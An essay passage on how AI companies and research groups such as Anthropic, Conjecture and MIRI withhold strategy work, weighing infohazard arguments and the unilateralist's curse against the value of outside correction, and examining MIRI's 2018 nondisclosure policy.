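# Secrecy in AI strategy work and the loss of outside review

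## What AI strategy work is and how it comes to be withheld

AI strategy work is reasoning about which actions, policies or research bets would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Its questions include whether governments should slow the training of new models, whether a worried researcher does more good inside an AI company or outside one, and which line of safety research deserves the next grant. Technical results, such as a new training method or a test score, can inform the answers but do not provide them. Company executives, nonprofit researchers, academics and charitable funders all do this work. Much of what they write stays in internal memos, invitation-only documents and unpublished research, so people who are free to criticise it cannot read it.

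Definitions in the field are loose. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, of the research group Convergence, define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between values research, on what to aim for, and tactics research, on how to carry out a plan, and they admit that the line between strategy and tactics is blurry. They reserve "AI strategy" for plans to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Company planning about AI is broader. AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* describes one typical product of strategy work as a plan for how the relevant actors should behave or, more generally, a playbook that changes with what its users observe.

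### A memo about staying at the frontier

Suppose the founders of an AI company started it because they feared what advanced AI might do. A senior employee writes a memo to the company's leadership, arguing that it should still keep its models among the most capable in the world (what the industry calls "the frontier"), because rivals imitate the leading companies and ignore the rest.

The memo is invented, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly argued along these lines for years. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) based the case mainly on research: some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so the people who study them need an organisation that works with such models. The essay conceded that safety-motivated work could speed up dangerous technology. Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, puts more weight on influence in *We Must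 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, through a mechanism he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

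Written out as separate claims, the memo commits its author to at least these:

1. The company is more careful than whichever rival would lead in its place.
2. Rivals copy careful practices once recruits, customers or journalists reward them.
3. The pull on rivals is much stronger from the front than from slightly behind.
4. The speed that one more leading competitor adds to the field does less harm than the pull does good.
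5. The company will give up revenue, or its lead, when safety calls for it.
6. No other course, such as negotiating a joint slowdown, would do better.

A critic can at least partly test every one of them. The story about recruits is probably the easiest to check. A critic could compare when Anthropic adopted each practice with when, or whether, its rivals did, and former candidates could confirm what they told whom. Until someone does that, the evidence is the recollection of the man whose strategy it supports. Some critics of the strategy accept the point anyway. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

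It is less clear how much being in front matters. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei told the critic Nathan Calvin that the forces are "hugely more effective" from the frontier. Yet in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei allows that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If the difference is small, second place with less acceleration might be the better choice.

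Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for almost two years and led a research infrastructure team there, thinks the acceleration has been significant. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he attributes it to Anthropic's own advances, Chinese developers who train on its models' outputs, and pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. This is an insider's informed judgement rather than a measurement. In the same letter, he credits Anthropic with real contributions to safety.

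Calvin and Amodei each listed evidence on whether Anthropic would make sacrifices. Calvin's list included computing deals worth $500 billion and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei's included unusually strict safeguards against biological misuse and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when AI regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, agrees that the items on Amodei's list were major sacrifices, though he suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Andy Matuschak had raised the same issue in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay. He complained that the essay didn't discuss the incentives that founders, funders and staff would face to accelerate, or whether other labs would take any notice of published safety work.

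Critics have also disputed the claim that no better course exists. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and China has hampered cooperation, which would mean the strategy makes its own alternative look worse.

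All these people were responding to public statements or to conduct they could observe. None of them would have seen the memo.

### Why argument has to do most of the checking

The frontier memo could be wrong without its author ever finding out. An engineer who gets a load calculation wrong will usually find out, because the beam sags or the test fails, and a colleague can repeat the test. But the memo's central claim depends on comparing a world with the company in it to a world without, and nobody can observe the second. If a catastrophe happens, it may then be too late to correct the plan. If none happens, the strategy may have helped, done nothing, or done harm that was hidden by good luck.

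Rozendal and colleagues concede much of this about their own field. They write that a strategy project's value is hard to assess even after it ends, because consequences are difficult to trace back to it, and that the unspoken models people act on in young fields are often wrong because they have received little thought and no feedback. In the discussion under the essay, one author remarked that companies have a clear feedback mechanism, profit, "that we lack". Profit does not help an AI company answer the question in the memo either, because its revenue could grow just as fast if its presence were making the race worse.

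Some parts of a strategy can be checked within months, such as whether a rival adopted a practice. Whether the strategy as a whole was right takes longer to learn, and most of the available checking consists of someone reading the reasoning and pointing out false premises or missing alternatives. Rozendal and colleagues mention that the recommendations of strategy research are general and some way from action, which should help by leaving more chances to correct a mistake. But this helps only if someone is looking for mistakes in the meantime, and some strategy work, such as a memo to a chief executive, can be very close to action.

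Outside scrutiny here means criticism by people who neither work for the author's organisation nor need its permission to publish. Colleagues can be good critics, and they know facts that outsiders do not. But they tend to share the author's premises, and their salaries may depend on the same plan. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but writes that he did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. One former employee's account is weak evidence about a whole company, though the difficulty he describes is common. *Approaches to strategic disagreement*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly argues that leaders in general are biased and should seek out the people who disagree with them most strongly and the evidence that would reverse their strategies.

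A consultant who reads everything and has no permission to publish can improve a plan, but nobody else can tell whether they did.

### Who does the work, and where they discuss it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the organisations relevant here. MIRI (2017) described itself as a Berkeley research nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. It worked for years on technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and turned towards policy and outreach in 2024. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky are among the best-known critics of the AI companies.

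The frontier AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They also do a lot of strategy work, because they have to decide what to build, when to release it and which laws to ask for. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviews some of the companies' risk assessments with access to nonpublic material.

Funders do strategy work because they have to choose between causes. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, set up a team to investigate and document the beliefs behind its priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leading that team before he moved to Anthropic. People move between outside organizations and AI companies fairly often. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both employers before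 he published it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

Much of the public argument takes place on personal blogs, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. These venues lack the formal gatekeeping of a journal. Anyone can post a long criticism of a company's strategy, under a pseudonym if they like, and the company can ignore it.

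### How work stays out of view

A few organisations have a declared policy on information hazards (infohazards), which are risks of harm from spreading true information. The *Information Hazard Policy* of Conjecture, a London AI startup, classifies projects as secret, private or public. Staff may share secret projects only with specific individuals, and private ones with a looser group. An appointed coordinator and the project's leader assign the level. The policy targets capability insights, which are ideas that help someone build more powerful AI, whatever their original purpose. It explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. If asked directly, staff should admit that they are withholding information under a policy and explain why. Outsiders therefore know that hidden projects exist, but not how many there are or what they concern. MIRI has a similar rule from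 2018, under which most results stay internal unless someone decides to release them.

A private draft is a document that its author shares by invitation for comment and may never publish. The author alone decides who reads it, without any policy, and typically chooses friends, colleagues and other people whose opinion they want. Outsiders seldom know the draft exists unless someone mentions it or a later publication thanks its commenters. Even then, they cannot easily tell whether the draft is unfinished or the author finished it and chose to withhold it.

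Company confidentiality covers the most consequential documents, which stay internal by default. An employee needs permission to publish, and nobody has to give a reason for keeping a memo internal. Management decides, and the readers are some or all of the staff, along with any investors or officials the company chooses to brief. Outsiders can assume that a large company plans, but they often cannot tell whether a given plan exists. In late 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, writing up a point of Yudkowsky's, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans with the sensitive parts blurred. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, secret or otherwise. A commenter, who like Yudkowsky had no document to cite, replied that they would be very surprised if the companies had done so little strategic thinking, though less surprised if nobody had written it down clearly.

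Critics in that position have to infer a company's strategy from its conduct. CA23 argues that Anthropic's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for safety research, and then continue. This reconstruction may be right, but Anthropic never published it in that form and can disown any part of it. A critic quoting the company's own memo would not have that problem.

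Internal strategy documents occasionally leak. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message that Amodei had sent to staff about taking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder reported that he acknowledged the money would "enrich dictators". He argued that the region had $100 billion or more in capital and that Anthropic needed funds on that scale to stay on the frontier, a justification also described in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). In this message, which was meant only for employees, he justified a real decision with the same premise as the invented memo.

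### Why people withhold it

Preventing harm is the motive for secrecy that organisations most readily defend in public. Anthropic explained in a 2023 essay that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up such progress. Disclosing strategy can carry a different risk, since opponents who learn of a plan can frustrate it, as Rozendal and colleagues note.

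Companies often have a commercial reason to withhold the same work. Research that would speed up the field would also help Anthropic's competitors, so an outsider who sees only that Anthropic has not published it cannot tell which reason led to the decision. Zarkesh counts figures on how well each lab's base models predict text among the industry's most closely guarded information. OpenAI published its own figures in 2026 with no assurance that rivals would do the same, so a company can give up such a secret when it sees a reason to.

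Protecting reputation is a simpler reason to withhold strategy work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei had to walk back an internal memo after it became public. A blunt judgement of a rival may help people plan around that rival, but an executive who expects to see it in the press will leave it out or soften it.

Some strategy work is withheld as a political tactic. In autumn 2026 Anthropic sent a draft AI safety bill to a small number of congressional offices, according to a statement its head of federal affairs made after the draft leaked, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Negotiators have ordinary reasons to show an opening text to a few people first, but as a result critics outside those offices first read the bill through a leak.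 Bensinger's challenge allowed for a gentler tactic, in which an organisation stays vague about a strange but good idea so that a short public version doesn't put people off it.

Strategy work is also withheld for convenience, because writing for strangers takes weeks and colleagues already know the background. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares gave the wish to move quickly and the effort of explaining the work as reasons for MIRI's rule, alongside the worry about capability insights.

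A single document can fall under all of these. The frontier memo might contain a paragraph on an unpublished training method, an estimate of how many months behind each rival is, an unflattering account of another chief executive, a list of senators to approach, and ten pages of shorthand that only colleagues could follow. Its owner can cite any one of those as the reason for keeping the whole memo private. Only the paragraph on the training method contains a capability insight, and that paragraph does not include the claim that rivals copy careful companies.

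## The infohazard argument for withholding, and how far it covers strategy

According to the infohazard argument, some true information does more harm than good once it spreads, so whoever has it should keep it to themselves. Scientists made this argument about nuclear fission and dangerous viruses long before AI companies did. The argument clearly covers the training method in the frontier memo, but it is less obvious how much of the rest it covers.

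### How true information can do harm

The usual definition of an infohazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It covers truths that can cause harm or enable someone else to cause it, but not falsehoods. Bostrom catalogues the ways truths can hurt people, but he does not estimate how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling something an infohazard therefore does not show that anyone should hide it.

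Some of Bostrom's categories concern what the information contains. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without specifics. For example, knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to things that are already public. An adversary cannot investigate every way of doing harm, so a defender who publishes a careful list of their own worst weaknesses has done much of the adversary's searching. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea, since people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable.

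Other categories depend on who learns the information. It may strengthen someone who wants to hurt us (enemy hazard) or a rival who only wants to win (competitiveness hazard). It may also weaken someone's ability to commit credibly to a course of action (commitment hazard), as when others learn a negotiator's real minimum. Progress in a field can give people dangerous abilities regardless of any existing rivalry or who is ahead (development hazard). Sharing information can also damage the speaker's reputation (signalling hazard). For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, and society then loses their work on it.

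The definition is broad enough to include harms that other people might welcome. Bostrom remarks that a criminal faces an information hazard if somebody may report his whereabouts to the police. A company likewise faces one if a rival could read its memo and win its customers. Anyone arguing that secrecy serves the public therefore has to show harm to someone other than the secret's keeper, and calling the information a hazard isn't enough to show that.

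Bostrom is also wary of the people who would apply the infohazard argument. He writes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on privacy. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing. He also lists secrecy as a possible source of harm, through what he calls a norm hazard, in which convenient exceptions wear down the habits of truth-seeking and truthful reporting.

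### Openness about code and openness about plans

Six years later, Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked which kinds of openness would make advanced AI safer. He worried less that sharing algorithms and source code would speed up progress than that it would make the race closer. Suppose that designing and testing the controls for a very advanced AI takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can take those six months and still be ahead. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the leader may be only weeks ahead, and pausing would give the lead to somebody less careful. A close race also makes it harder for the leader to adopt safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

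Bostrom cited the value of outside criticism as a reason for openness. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether an AI works but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking can more easily distort their beliefs about safety. Outsiders can correct for this. He allows one exception: an unusually altruistic and safety-minded group might find that less conscientious outsiders dilute its focus. Any organisation that thinks well of itself would be tempted to claim this exception, and the founders in the memo surely would.

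Bostrom's tentative conclusions differ by subject. He judges openness about safety techniques to be good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He thinks openness about capabilities and expected progress has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance, since it favours projects whose aims many people share and may build trust between competitors. Although secrecy advocates took their vocabulary from him, he also thinks it desirable for outsiders to supervise a project's plans and goals.

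### One careless release, one needless veto

Suppose ten people separately hold the same dangerous idea. Nine decide to say nothing and the tenth publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this will happen too often even if all ten mean well. In their model, releasing the idea has a true value V, which is negative here because release would do net harm. Each person sees only an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out positive. Call the probability of that mistake p. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all N of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that somebody publishes is therefore

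P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, the probability that somebody publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The model assumes that nobody is selfish and that errors lean neither way on average, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value of release is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly favoring release, and with four people the chance of release is about half.

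The same calculation counts against secrecy when each person has a veto. Suppose now that release would do good, all ten people must agree to it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The probability that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the group blocks a good release about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

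Bostrom and colleagues consider several remedies. The holders can pool their reasoning, though this may require disclosing the information in dispute. Each can instead set a higher bar by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and four people only if it exceeds 1. They can also vote. If release needs six votes out of ten, the figures above imply a wrongful release about three times in a million and a wrongful block about 0.2% of the time. Those rates assume that people make mistakes independently. Ten colleagues who share the same premises may all make the same mistake, and a vote would not reveal it.

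The historical evidence for deferring to the group is weak, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Most of the people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the theory on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows whether the AI field now leans towards deferring or acting alone.

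For a frontier company's strategy memo, who can release or block it matters more than the history. The worry about careless release applies best to ideas that several groups reach independently, such as a training method, because any one of them can release the idea. A memo usually belongs to one company. To publish it, an employee might need agreement from a manager, the lawyers, the communications team and the chief executive, and any of them can refuse. By the same reasoning, companies will publish too few of these memos. Leaks bring back the risk of careless release, because any employee with a copy can release the memo alone.

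### Conjecture's consent rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) starts from a calculation about leaks. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. This is the unilateralist's formula again, with leakers in place of optimists. The company concluded from the calculation that it could not share secrets with its whole staff.

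Under the policy, each secret project has an access document naming everyone who knows about it. For a private project, the document lists groups, which might include another research organisation. The coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask him to start a project as secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret by default. Staff should share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, which reduces leaks but leaves less for a later reviewer to read.

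Opening a project up is harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree before it can move from secret to private. Before it can move from private to public, every member must agree again, and the members must consult trusted outsiders and get approval from a strong majority of those outsiders. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others, as the trusted outsiders.

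The veto calculation shows how often such rules can block a harmless release. Suppose a project has five members and each person consulted would wrongly object to a harmless release one time in ten. The move from secret to private needs the agreement of all five members and the coordinator, which has probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. Suppose the move to public also needs approval from three of four outsiders, which has a probability of about 95%. If the members judge afresh at that point, the project gets through both moves about 30% of the time. If everyone who agreed once always agrees again, it gets through about half the time. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because colleagues talk to each other and may drop a bad objection. The same rules also make a wrongful release extremely unlikely, and for a technique that trains networks faster, that may well justify blocking some harmless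 releases.

A commenter from Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, objected to the rules on practical grounds. The commenter argued that consensus is too slow for an organisation that needs to move fast, and that one person should own each decision. The commenter added that consulting outsiders could turn days into months, so they should at least agree in advance to answer within a set time. Another worry was that no single colleague would know all the secrets Leahy knew, so he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategic situation with. The commenter suggested that a second person should know everything. This matters for strategy work because a chief executive can't get a second opinion on a plan from colleagues who each know only some of the facts behind it, or from outsiders, who know even less.

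Little of the frontier memo falls within the policy as written, because most of it has nothing to do with AI capabilities. But the policy treats any hint that Conjecture is interested in a known technique for training networks faster as hazardous, so a memo that named such a technique would break the rules even without explaining it. The policy also keeps whole projects secret, because individual ideas are hard to track. Conjecture acknowledges that this makes more material secret than necessary. A sound argument about strategy could become secret merely because somebody filed it with a secret project.

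### Weighing a release

Whatever procedure an organisation uses, someone eventually has to compare the good and the harm that publication would do. A simple version of the comparison is to publish when

U + C > (1 − a) × H.

Here U is the value other people get from using the information, C is the value of the corrections they send back, H is the harm if the information spreads, and a is the probability that others would soon find it anyway. The discount for a matters a good deal. Bostrom notes that research published long before the dangerous stage of AI development may have spread widely by then anyway, so hiding it early would achieve little.

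In a hypothetical case, the harm from publishing an idea is 100, but there is an 80% chance that others will find it anyway, so the discounted harm is 20. The value of use is 8 and the value of correction is 25, for a total benefit of 33, so the author should publish. An author who forgets about correction would compare 8 with 20 and keep the document private.

Release rules often leave out the value of outside correction. Conjecture's notes say that asking many people about one's work helps a lot, but its conditions for going public don't include any estimate of what outsiders might correct. Anthropic has described weighing the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI. That benefit could in principle include correction, but the description doesn't mention it. Some LessWrong writers favor a test based only on whether an idea helps safety more than it helps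 capabilities. Each of these rules is based on what readers would do with the information, assuming it is correct.

This omission does little harm for a training method, because the company can run the method and see whether it works. For an argument about strategy, the omitted factor may be the largest in the comparison. Authors also have trouble estimating it, because they would have to put a value on errors they don't believe they have made.

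The chance of independent discovery affects use and correction differently. Some researchers reason that withholding an idea loses little if others will publish it soon. This is right about the value of use, so strictly speaking U should be discounted too. With the numbers above, the discount would cut U from 8 to 1.6, and the author should still publish. The same reasoning doesn't apply to correction, because a rival who publishes the same training trick does nothing to find the mistake in somebody else's plan.

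The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that whole institutions suffer when they go uncorrected. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* explains his view that secrecy shields an institution from outside accountability, which leaves the corrupted people responsible for identifying the corruption. He expected states that develop technology in secret to gain at first and fall behind later. Defenders of secrecy answer that intelligence agencies have lasted for decades, and that the US National Security Agency probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before it appeared in the open literature. That is fair evidence that secret technical work can succeed. But code-breakers can test their methods on a code, and the author of the frontier memo has no such test.

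### The frontier memo, part by part

The training method is the easiest part to judge. Publishing it would create an idea hazard, a development hazard, and a loss to the company. Outsiders could correct little that the company wouldn't find through its own experiments. The company should leave it out, and critics of the strategy will have little need for it.

Whether to publish an estimate of how many months each rival is behind needs more thought. If a company shows that a rival is closer than people believed, both may feel less able to pause. A forecast that very powerful AI is a year away could have the same effect on governments. But a mistaken estimate can also push the organisation that holds it to race, even if it is never published. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might allow an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he resolved to tell nobody.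 When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom considers the fear reasonable given what people knew when the project began, and nobody could have settled the matter by publishing an article in wartime. Even so, the case shows how much can follow from one wrong belief about a rival. AI companies know less about each other than their public statements suggest, and each could learn something from informed criticism of its estimate. A company might reasonably publish its method and general conclusion while holding back figures that came from confidential sources.

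Opponents could use the list of senators to reach the same offices first. This is an ordinary enemy hazard, although the "enemy" may be a citizens' group with a legitimate objection to the bill. Disclosure would do little harm after the vote, when the list would be of little use to anyone. A commitment hazard would arise if the memo recorded the weakest terms on which the company would accept a joint slowdown, because other companies would then offer those terms and no better. But if each company is privately willing to slow down when the others do, secrecy may prevent an agreement that all of them want.

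Some plans lose little or nothing when opponents read them. In 2024 MIRI announced that its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. AI companies could read this and lobby against it, but MIRI needed governments to adopt the idea and could hardly persuade them without stating it. A plan's owner can publish its aim, the reasons for it and the expected effects while keeping details such as senators' names and the terms of a negotiation private. If the plan is already written, those details can be redacted.

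If the unflattering account of another chief executive is an infohazard at all, it is a signalling hazard. It mostly threatens the company's own reputation, and Conjecture's policy would not cover it.

The remaining material is the argument for staying at the frontier, which a reader can't use to train a model. Publishing it could still do some harm, because another worried founder might find it convincing and start one more frontier company. But Anthropic has already published its own versions, so one more would add little harm. If the reasoning is wrong, that founder is also the person who most needs to see it alongside the objections. In the comparison above, C is large and (1 − a) × H is close to zero.

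### If nearly every idea about AI is hazardous

Some people on LessWrong would reject that sorting exercise. They think almost any idea about AI is potentially hazardous, and that safety researchers should share such ideas only in private with people they trust. They argue that far more people, with far more money, are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so an idea useful to both groups probably helps the first group more. Researchers can seldom tell in advance which ideas those will be, and they can't take an idea back once they have published it. People who hold this view also think it's no excuse that an idea is already public, because nobody has noticed everything that is public and each mention brings the idea to more people.

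This reasoning can extend to strategy because a plan usually makes sense only if its author believes certain facts, and a clever rival can work out those facts from the plan. One commenter gave the example of the Space Shuttle. The official claim that it would save money was implausible, so the Soviets inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready for it. According to the commenter, no such use existed, but if one had, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. Similarly, if a memo recommended a sudden change of research priorities, rivals could infer that something had worked, even if the memo didn't identify it.

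In the discussion under Rozendal and colleagues' essay on strategy research, one commenter went further and argued that public strategy work probably does net harm, because good work runs into infohazards and bad work creates confusion. Another commenter thought that strategy research could raise risks mainly by drawing attention to dangerous possibilities, and so would not discuss the details in public. That refusal follows from the belief, but it also means that readers have to take the belief on trust.

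Researchers who reject the general case for silence argue that it could slow safety research more than it slows capabilities research. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, and the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%, whereas silence might slow safety research by 50%. This comparison assumes that safety researchers don't produce unusually useful capability ideas by accident. Some people dispute that, pointing to training models on human feedback, which came partly out of safety work and helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. Others argue that AI companies ignore most new ideas until experiments show they work, so a stray remark about a training method is less dangerous than a tested result.

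Most strategic argument contains no recipe, which is a simpler reply to the case for withholding it. Rozendal answered the commenter who considered public strategy work harmful with good examples that anyone can read, including the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The commenter replied that those examples did not come from a public process, and that private discussion can lead to good publications. That may be true, but it supports thinking privately before publishing, and the frontier memo's owner has no plan to publish. Even the call for silence on LessWrong made an exception for writing that improves people's judgement or helps developers see that their safety plans will fail. That exception would cover a public reply to the memo arguing that a joint slowdown would do better than another company at the frontier.

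## MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy and what outsiders could learn

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the decision as a break with the computer science norm of posting papers free online, and as the most extreme reaction so far to worries about dangerous AI research. MIRI explained the policy at length, worked under it for years, and said publicly how the main project behind it turned out, which gives outsiders more to go on than most organisations that withhold work provide.

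Under the policy, most of what MIRI's researchers found would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" it. MIRI said it would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. A result could stay private without anyone showing that it was dangerous. A later comment on LessWrong described a lighter version, in which researchers could publish a result without much procedure if they all thought it should obviously be public.

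Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the announcement with several colleagues and signed it. He described the research only in outline. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, and the resulting network is very hard to interpret. MIRI wanted new foundations that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares called the purpose "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on.

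### Why MIRI closed its research

Soares gave five reasons for the policy, three of which have little to do with infohazards and could apply to harmless research too. First, MIRI was in a hurry because it thought smarter-than-human AI might arrive before anyone understood how to control it. Second, he doubted that half-formed ideas would help other people much. For example, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could reasonably wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood why MIRI had done the work, and he concluded that they weren't getting much from it. Third, he thought researchers would find the important insights faster if they didn't have to explain themselves to a wide audience.

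The fourth reason was the fear of capability insights, which Soares explained with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered image classifiers, even though a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing results that resembled probability theory might speed up the technology MIRI feared. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind they would be, and he favoured waiting, possibly for a very long time.

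He acknowledged that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close, because new foundations would then have no time to influence it. He still didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The delay may therefore have protected less than MIRI hoped, though nobody could have known that in 2018.

The remaining reason was psychological. According to Soares, researchers who fear that an idea could help capabilities tend to shy away from it unless they have already thought through the consequences, which they usually haven't. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that discussions would stay private, and researchers reported thinking more freely and widely. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before publication. This benefit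 depends on researchers being afraid, whether or not the ideas are dangerous. The evidence is MIRI researchers' accounts of their own thinking, which have some value, but people often enjoy retreats for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

MIRI's reasons for not publishing were so mixed that an outsider could not tell whether a piece of unpublished work was dangerous, unfinished or tedious to explain, and each would call for a different remedy. Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong under the title *On MIRI's new research directions*. One commenter there proposed that MIRI post rough scraps once it understood an area well enough to be confident that the scraps were safe to share. The commenter thought dedicated readers would get through them without a formal paper. This would save most of the work of writing up results, but it would not help with an idea whose consequences nobody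 could foresee, or with a researcher who thinks better without an audience.

### The costs MIRI expected to pay

MIRI acknowledged several drawbacks of its policy. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and it would do less to speed up other people's work. Visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere would give it less useful feedback. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about failing to speed up others. He thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full, including the loss of outside feedback.

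MIRI at least listed the loss of correction by outsiders among the policy's drawbacks, which most organisations' release rules do not. But it treated this as lost help with research, to be weighed against the time researchers would save. Soares expected the policy to speed up the work on balance. He did not discuss the possibility that outsiders might have told MIRI to stop.

MIRI could accept the loss partly because it needed outsiders less than before. Soares explained that these same drawbacks had kept it from adopting such a policy years earlier, and that the policy had become workable now that money was less of a constraint and outreach was less of a priority. A charity with reserves and a few large supporters can go longer without outsiders' questions than one that has to show its work to many donors every year to persuade them.

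In an unusual caveat, Soares said that he was conveying what he believed and was not "trying to give an argument that would cause any rational person" in his position to choose the same strategy. The caveat was candid, and nobody owes the public a proof. But it meant that critics could dispute the premises he mentioned while knowing that he hadn't given his full case.

Critics still saw drawbacks in the policy. A commenter who planned a dissertation on related problems feared that it would cover ideas MIRI already had, although he thought the policy might be beneficial overall. Another pointed out that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were still students, who would normally prepare by reading MIRI's latest work. Ben Pace called closed research a very bad strategy for building up the field, but he found the decision sensible for an organisation that wanted only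 to make research progress, and the argument about focus persuaded him. A fourth commenter cited a practice attributed to NASA, in which three teams independently write the same software and the spacecraft follows the majority, because three teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. On that view, the field would benefit from several safety teams working on the same problem. The teams could catch each other's mistakes only if they compared their work at some point.

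### A public bet with private evidence

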